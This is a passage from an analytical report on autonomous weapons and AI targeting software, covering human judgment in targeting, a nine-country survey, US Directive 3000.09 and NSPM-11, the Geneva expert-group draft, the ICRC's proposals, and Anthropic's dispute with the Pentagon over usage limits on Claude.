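Artillery is a harder case for Asaro's principle. If someone must consider each person who dies, most shelling is wrong, and so are air strikes whose planners accept the deaths of 15 neighbours without considering each of them. If considering the people in one place as a group is enough, a commander may meet the requirement by carefully studying a small area before launching an autonomous weapon there. The principle therefore either rules out much of ordinary warfare or allows some autonomous weapons.

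Artillery is a weaker objection to the argument from refusal. The gunner can change his mind until he fires, and the shell lands within a minute or so, but a munition without a radio link may circle for hours after anyone could last have chosen to spare the target.

### Does a 20-second approval count?

Asaro described this problem in 2012, long before the reports about Lavender. He imagined a poorly trained person at a screen who has to verify a stream of targets and press a button to authorise each attack. He wrote that such a person "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro holds that the decision-maker needs time, training and relevant information, and must be accountable. He considers it unethical to deliberately design a system that leaves no such decision-maker in charge.

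One way to apply his principle is to ask whether anything about the target could have led to a refusal. The Israeli officers who mostly checked that a target was male would have rejected a woman, but almost nothing else could have changed their decision. Their check does not amount to considering a life, though a final 20-second look after hours of watching might.

Asaro's argument also applies to how an army selects its targets, because he counts a system as an autonomous weapon if it automates either the targeting or the attack without direct human control, even if its parts are in different countries. If software chooses a target and nobody seriously reconsiders the choice, the wrong has largely happened before the attack begins.

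Shany and Shereshevsky require that a human be able to choose whether to attack. An officer who fully trusts the software to identify fighters can still decline to kill one. They consider this formal ability to choose sufficient, even under strong automation bias, and note that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors. They also accept a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can stop an attack. A munition that gives its operator ten seconds to abort would pass their test, but not if it had no radio link.

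This is hard to reconcile with their best example. Orwell held fire because he saw the man's trousers. An officer who sees only a name, a score and an address is just as free to refuse, but has almost nothing to prompt him to. Software that only recommends targets can therefore remove the occasions for mercy even though a person still decides. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves warn that tools for identifying targets could lead an army to attack every target the law allows, which is what they fear from autonomous weapons.

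Heyns's argument falls somewhere between the two. A man asleep at home cannot appeal to an officer who has never seen him, but the officer, unlike an autonomous weapon, could still have a change of heart.

Some critics object that a list generated by software already reduces people to data. Lavender's scores are an example. But analysts with card indexes also worked from records, and armies kept target lists long before they had computers. Reducing people to data becomes a serious wrong when nobody looks beyond the record before acting on it. The objection therefore applies to selecting targets as much as to firing, and it can apply to a list drawn up by hand.

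Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about arrest, detention and deportation. An officer with discretion could make an exception for a traveller whose passport expired yesterday and whose father is dying, but an automatic gate cannot.

### Public attitudes in nine countries

Public opinion may have some legal relevance here. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old and appears in several treaties on war, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" for cases that no specific rule covers. Lawyers dispute how much it requires.

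*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. The averages below give each country equal weight.

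| Use of AI | Lethal force | Automation | Average | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Low | 5.27 | Finland 5.04, China 5.50 |
| Recommending evacuation routes during combat | No | Medium | 5.15 | Britain 4.94, China 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | High | 5.10 | Britain 4.71, China 5.52 |
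| Identifying targets for future air strikes | Yes | Low | 5.05 | Britain 4.67, China 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Medium | 4.92 | Britain 4.45, China 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | High | 4.51 | Britain 3.89, Taiwan 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system came last in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Going from a system that suggests attacks to one that carries them out lowered the average by about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). The same step for non-lethal uses lowered it by only 0.05 points. People seem to care about human control when a system kills, but the difference is modest.

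American respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, giving the statement an average of 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated the autonomous system at 4.31. The wording may explain part of this gap, because the question described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which could suggest tanks rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon.

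They also examined which attitudes were associated with support. Respondents one standard deviation above average in perceiving benefits from AI rated the six uses 0.63 points higher, other things being equal. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with the overall rating (-0.02 points). For the autonomous lethal system alone, the figures were +0.74 for perceived benefits and -0.17 for principled opposition.

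These averages may overstate support, because people with stronger principled opposition were more likely to give no rating. The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

Armed forces act in their citizens' name and with their money, so it would count against a weapon's legitimacy if most citizens thought its use improper. By that standard, the survey supports the legitimacy of decision support more than that of autonomous weapons, though it doesn't show that the public generally rejects either. It cannot settle whether the killing is wrong. The best predictor of support was a belief in AI's benefits, which included helping the economy and political parties' communication with voters. Neither benefit affects what an army owes the person it is about to kill. The survey also left out Ukraine and other active war zones,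 where people have the most reason to think about being targeted.

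## Which weapons rules and contracts depend on the degree of autonomy?

Governments and companies that write rules for weapons that kill without human intervention have to decide what counts as intervention, because the definition determines which weapons need special approval and which ones a treaty might ban. These rules add to the law of armed conflict, which applies both to systems that recommend and to systems that act.

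### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, and the Federation of American Scientists quoted its definition of an autonomous weapon system at the time. That definition is close to the one in this report. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own announcement, described the core of the directive as unchanged. The old definition mentioned a "human operator" and the new one only an "operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

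The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), distinguishes three categories. The last column lists weapons that would fit them, including an Israeli weapon that the directive does not govern.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group of targets | Javelin |
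| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can step in and stop it | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Harpy |

These three categories correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. Formally, operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon.

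A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon to its target. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as she decides which targets to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision.

The operator may select a group instead of a single target, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not just any tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the directive leaves open. Aerial reconnaissance finds a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to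 the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

A similar problem arises if an operator loads a man's photograph into an armed drone, which then flies over a town looking for his face. The operator has chosen an individual, so a lawyer could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous. But the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the software decides which passer-by is the man in the photograph, so the drone could also be read as autonomous. Given how often police have arrested the wrong person after a face match, it seems safer to treat the drone as autonomous.

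### Which weapons need senior approval

All weapons the directive covers must go through testing and a legal review. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them in the first round, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them in the second.

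In the first round, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or get more input from an operator. Before fielding, they look for evidence that operators understand the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. For instance, a munition approved to attack radars in a desert would need a new review before the military could set it to attack lorries in towns.

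Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. These weapons may select only equipment as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on deployment, again by attacking only equipment.
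4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

These exemptions give fairly sensible results for the armed drone at the ammunition depot. If the drone shoots down incoming rockets unless the guard vetoes it, the second exemption applies. If it attacks intruders unless he vetoes it, it needs senior approval, because intruders are people. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a veto worked well against rockets and very badly against people near a fence. But if the drone waits for the guard to press "approve", it is semi-autonomous and exempt, even if he has only 20 seconds and a blurred picture to judge by.

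The restriction to equipment targets protects people less than it seems to, because equipment can have people inside. In Iraq, Patriot batteries defending against missiles shot down two crewed aircraft.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for decision support. The directive's rules on testing and design apply to software built into a missile launcher that points out targets to an operator. Those rules may not apply if the same software runs on an office laptop and officers order air strikes based on its output, because nobody has classified the laptop as a weapon.

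Suppliers and commanders can also change a weapon's category without improving it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator has to make the final decision on each target. Engineering and operating procedure turn a potentially autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. Under the directive, whether the senior review applies depends on how the military intends to use the automatic capability.

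The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, to report yearly to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each attack. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon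 and situation.

A commander could therefore meet the requirement before launch, for example by learning which radars a loitering munition recognises, picking a stretch of empty desert where the enemy has such radars, and limiting the flight to 30 minutes. She could then have no contact with the munition after launch. So the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Horowitz told reporters in 2023.

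The directive's flexibility makes sense, because a rule strict enough for a drone that hunts people in a city would leave a warship defenceless against a volley of missiles. But the flexibility also makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the rule. If a commander thinks about a launch for ten minutes and the munition then kills a family, nobody can point to a minimum in the directive that he failed to meet.

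Pentagon officials have sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require this, and it defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human input. The official may have been describing military practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied it. But even as a description of practice, "always" is too strong, because American Patriot batteries were in automatic mode in Iraq in 2003.

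In October 2026, a congressional watchdog published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which involve weapons with target recognition. Officials acknowledged that these projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### The update that President Trump ordered

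On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It does not specify which parts of the directive should change.

The rest of the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that a supervisor watches and can switch off would meet that definition, so the memorandum does not commit the Pentagon to human approval, but it doesn't order the Pentagon to remove approval either.

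The law firm Crowell &amp; Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering. He worried that removing people from the process would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that he had helped draft the 2023 version so that it could accommodate new technology.

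The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the public rule, and it is unclear what the new version will change. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. Congress might know more than the public, because the law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

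### The Senate's defence bill

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but it cannot rewrite a law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would also list what a system needs to have:

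- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The second item could rule out more weapons than the directive does. The directive allows a munition to break off an attack by itself if it cannot stay within its limits. If "a way to intervene" means that a person must be able to contact the weapon during its flight, the second item would rule out a munition without a radio link. But a built-in timer might count as a way to end an attack, in which case a munition with one could be allowed.

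Outsiders have lacked such records for the strikes in Gaza and Iran. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they happen more often than disasters. If the Patriot's software had misclassified 50 friendly aircraft before it misclassified the Tornado, a repository might have revealed the pattern before anyone was killed.

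Part of the draft also covers decision support. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but that it does not explain what this judgment would involve. An officer who has 20 seconds to review each name might meet the requirement. The draft would also ban outright the military's use of AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

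The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It gave the job of testing them to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. With that cut, the office would probably have to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly.

None of this was law by early December. The House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to resolve.

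### The test in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and linked technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of those steps.

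Because of the word "and", a system meets the test only if it can identify, select and engage a target by itself. Suppose a drone identifies a man as a fighter, selects him from among ten others, flies to him and hovers until an operator presses a button. It falls outside the draft because it cannot engage him without a person. This holds even if the operator presses the button every time, so an army could avoid the rules by adding a button to each drone and telling operators always to press it.

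The draft has two levels of rules for the systems it covers. States may never use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, it says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

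One of the draft's measures is to restrict such weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would exclude weapons that target people, since a fighter is not an object. But the draft uses "should" for these measures, so it would not ban a munition that attacks anyone carrying a rocket launcher. The draft also calls on states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, but it does not cover systems that only recommend. This is odd, because automation bias does at least as much damage when people approve a machine's recommendations.

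The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 narrows one of the gaps in this test. The chair's understanding depends on what a system can do, so an army cannot exclude a drone that has an automatic mode by promising to leave the mode off. A drone that physically cannot attack until someone presses a button still falls outside the understanding. The American directive is more lenient toward drones with an automatic mode, because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the military intends.

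The chair's distinction between a particular group of targets and a general class also resembles the one in the American directive and will raise the same question about tanks that scatter.

### The review conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in November 2026 would authorise negotiations, but it did not. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news site. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on these weapons. The states postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the group has finished the draft.

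| Who | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the states that wanted a binding protocol |
| Switzerland, which presided | Called the compromise a "significant step forward" |
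| ICRC | Regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, and it criticised the new mandate as diluted.

The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has to produce a text instead of only discussing its possible contents. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without those states. Most states did this with landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting ban, and an autonomous weapons treaty without these three would leave out some of the states most likely to build such weapons.

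### What the ICRC wants to ban

The ICRC has proposed stricter rules since 2021. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

1. weapons that are so unpredictable that their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, and
2. weapons that target people.

It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. States could restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. States could also limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use, and require that people be able to supervise it and switch it off in time.

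The second ban would cover the loitering munition that mistook the farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. The table shows how much the munition's treatment depends on whether an operator has a button to press, even though the software has the same target profile and makes the same mistakes in every row.

| How the system works | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 draft | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
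| Software lists armed men on an office computer, and officers order air strikes | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| The munition finds an armed man and cannot attack until an operator approves | Testing and legal review, but no senior approval | Outside | Outside |
| The munition attacks unless an operator stops it within ten seconds | Senior approval | Inside, so states should limit its use | Ban |
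| The munition searches and attacks without a radio link | Senior approval | Inside, so states should limit its use | Ban |

The ICRC's proposal would completely ban the third munition, which strikes unless the operator objects, but would set no special rule for the second, which needs the operator's approval. This distinction makes sense if operators catch most of the mistakes. If they catch one in ten, the second munition would kill nearly as many farmers as the third but would not be banned. The general law of armed conflict and the state's own legal review would still apply to both.

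The ICRC's choice is still defensible, because inspectors can check whether a system has an approval button but not how often an operator catches errors. The button also lets the operator refuse. But the ban would work better alongside some rule for the first two rows.

### Should the rules cover targeting software?

In the CSIS paper on drones in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon system. They argue that the directive's definition is about what a system does, but that people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. They expect networked software to combine the sensor data, choose the targets and assign each drone a target in future.

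If a server directed 200 drones in this way, an official who inspected one drone would find a simple machine that flies to whatever target it receives. The official would have to inspect the server to discover that no person had selected the target. Bondar and Mande would therefore count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether it is part of a munition or is software that commands one.

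The proposal would mostly remove doubt and make sure that reviewers look at the server. The directive already counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if a person selects the target, so the 200 drones would not qualify. The Geneva draft's phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components could well include a server a thousand kilometres away.

Bondar and Mande's definition would also leave out most current decision support. Maven, for example, engages nothing without human intervention, because a person approves its recommendations. But Bondar and Mande later describe the definition much more broadly, as covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, and perhaps software that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. The two versions would lead to very different rules, and they do not choose between them. Their paper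 is meant to help the United States field autonomous systems faster, so the wider version should not be read as a plan to restrict decision support.

Just Security considers a smaller revision sufficient. It suggests that the Pentagon explain how its categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander. Scale AI calls the use of such agents "agentic warfare". An agent might propose an attack, reserve the aircraft and draft the order, leaving an officer only to approve it. The present categories depend on who selected the target, and in this case the agent may have selected it and the officer only approved the choice.

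States that want rules for decision support have roughly three options. They could include it in the instrument on autonomous weapons, write separate rules for it, or cover it through general commitments on military AI. The State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an example of the third. The Congressional Research Service reports that 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

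Including decision support in the same instrument would remove the incentive to add a meaningless human approval step. It would also reflect how people use these systems, since one attack can involve both systems that recommend and systems that act. But many of the proposed rules, such as requiring a self-destruct mechanism, make no sense for software that only recommends, and a limit on the area of operation doesn't fit a database that covers a whole country. The expert group has also spent years on a definition of autonomous weapons, and expanding it to include decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender would give every state with a modern military headquarters a reason to object.

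This is a strong argument for keeping decision support apart, but it can become an excuse for doing nothing about it. The talks on autonomous weapons have until 2028, and no comparable talks on targeting software have a deadline. General declarations cover both kinds of system and are easier to agree on, but they rarely require an army to change anything. Separate rules seem most promising if they concern how people review the software's recommendations. States could agree to record what the software recommended and how long the reviewer took, and to test reviewers with known false cases. Those duties would apply to munitions that need a person's approval to strike as well as to software that lists targets.

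### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also use a contract to limit how autonomously its system may be used. In early 2026, Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, fell out with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

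The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in either of the two uses, but it objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. So the disagreement was mostly about who should decide. It still mattered in practice, because the Pentagon's own directive allows fully autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them.

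After Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop working with it, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic sued.

Courts have so far reached different results in two cases, neither of which decides whether a limit on autonomous weapons is a good idea. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in northern California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) calls Anthropic's other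 case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, separate and narrower. Anthropic lost that case in September, when the court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling did not overturn Judge Lin's, because the Washington court does not hear appeals from California.

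Between the dispute and these rulings, NSPM-11 made such limits riskier for every supplier. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. It also orders them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little less clear. A hidden off switch plainly gives a company the power to prevent use, but courts may have to decide whether the memorandum also covers a contract term that the Pentagon has agreed to.

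The government has a reasonable argument about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it. But a company knows its model's weaknesses better than most of its customers do, and a supplier is right to object if a customer wants to use its product for a job the product cannot do. In an ordinary market, either side can refuse to do business with the other, and Judge Lin's order protects that freedom.

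Other critics have the opposite objection, that the weapons limit covers too little. It applies only when nobody approves the attack. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The limit did not prohibit these attacks as long as a person approved each one, whether that person spent two hours or 20 seconds on the target.

The limit on mass surveillance, by contrast, forbids a purpose regardless of the degree of autonomy. An agency that used Claude to compile files on millions of Americans would break that limit even if an analyst carefully checked every file. A similar limit for targeting might forbid the military from using the model to nominate people for attack, no matter who approves the nominations. Anthropic did not ask for such a limit, and the Pentagon would have had even less reason to agree to it.

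The company could instead have asked for conditions on human review, such as a minimum time per target or regular tests with false nominations. These would address the critics' complaint more directly than a ban on full autonomy does, but they would be much harder to enforce. A supplier may find out whether engineers have connected its model to a weapon, since that usually takes technical work. But it would need targeting records to find out how carefully officers in a classified operation read the model's recommendations, and even the leaders of the House defence committees do not seem to have seen those records.
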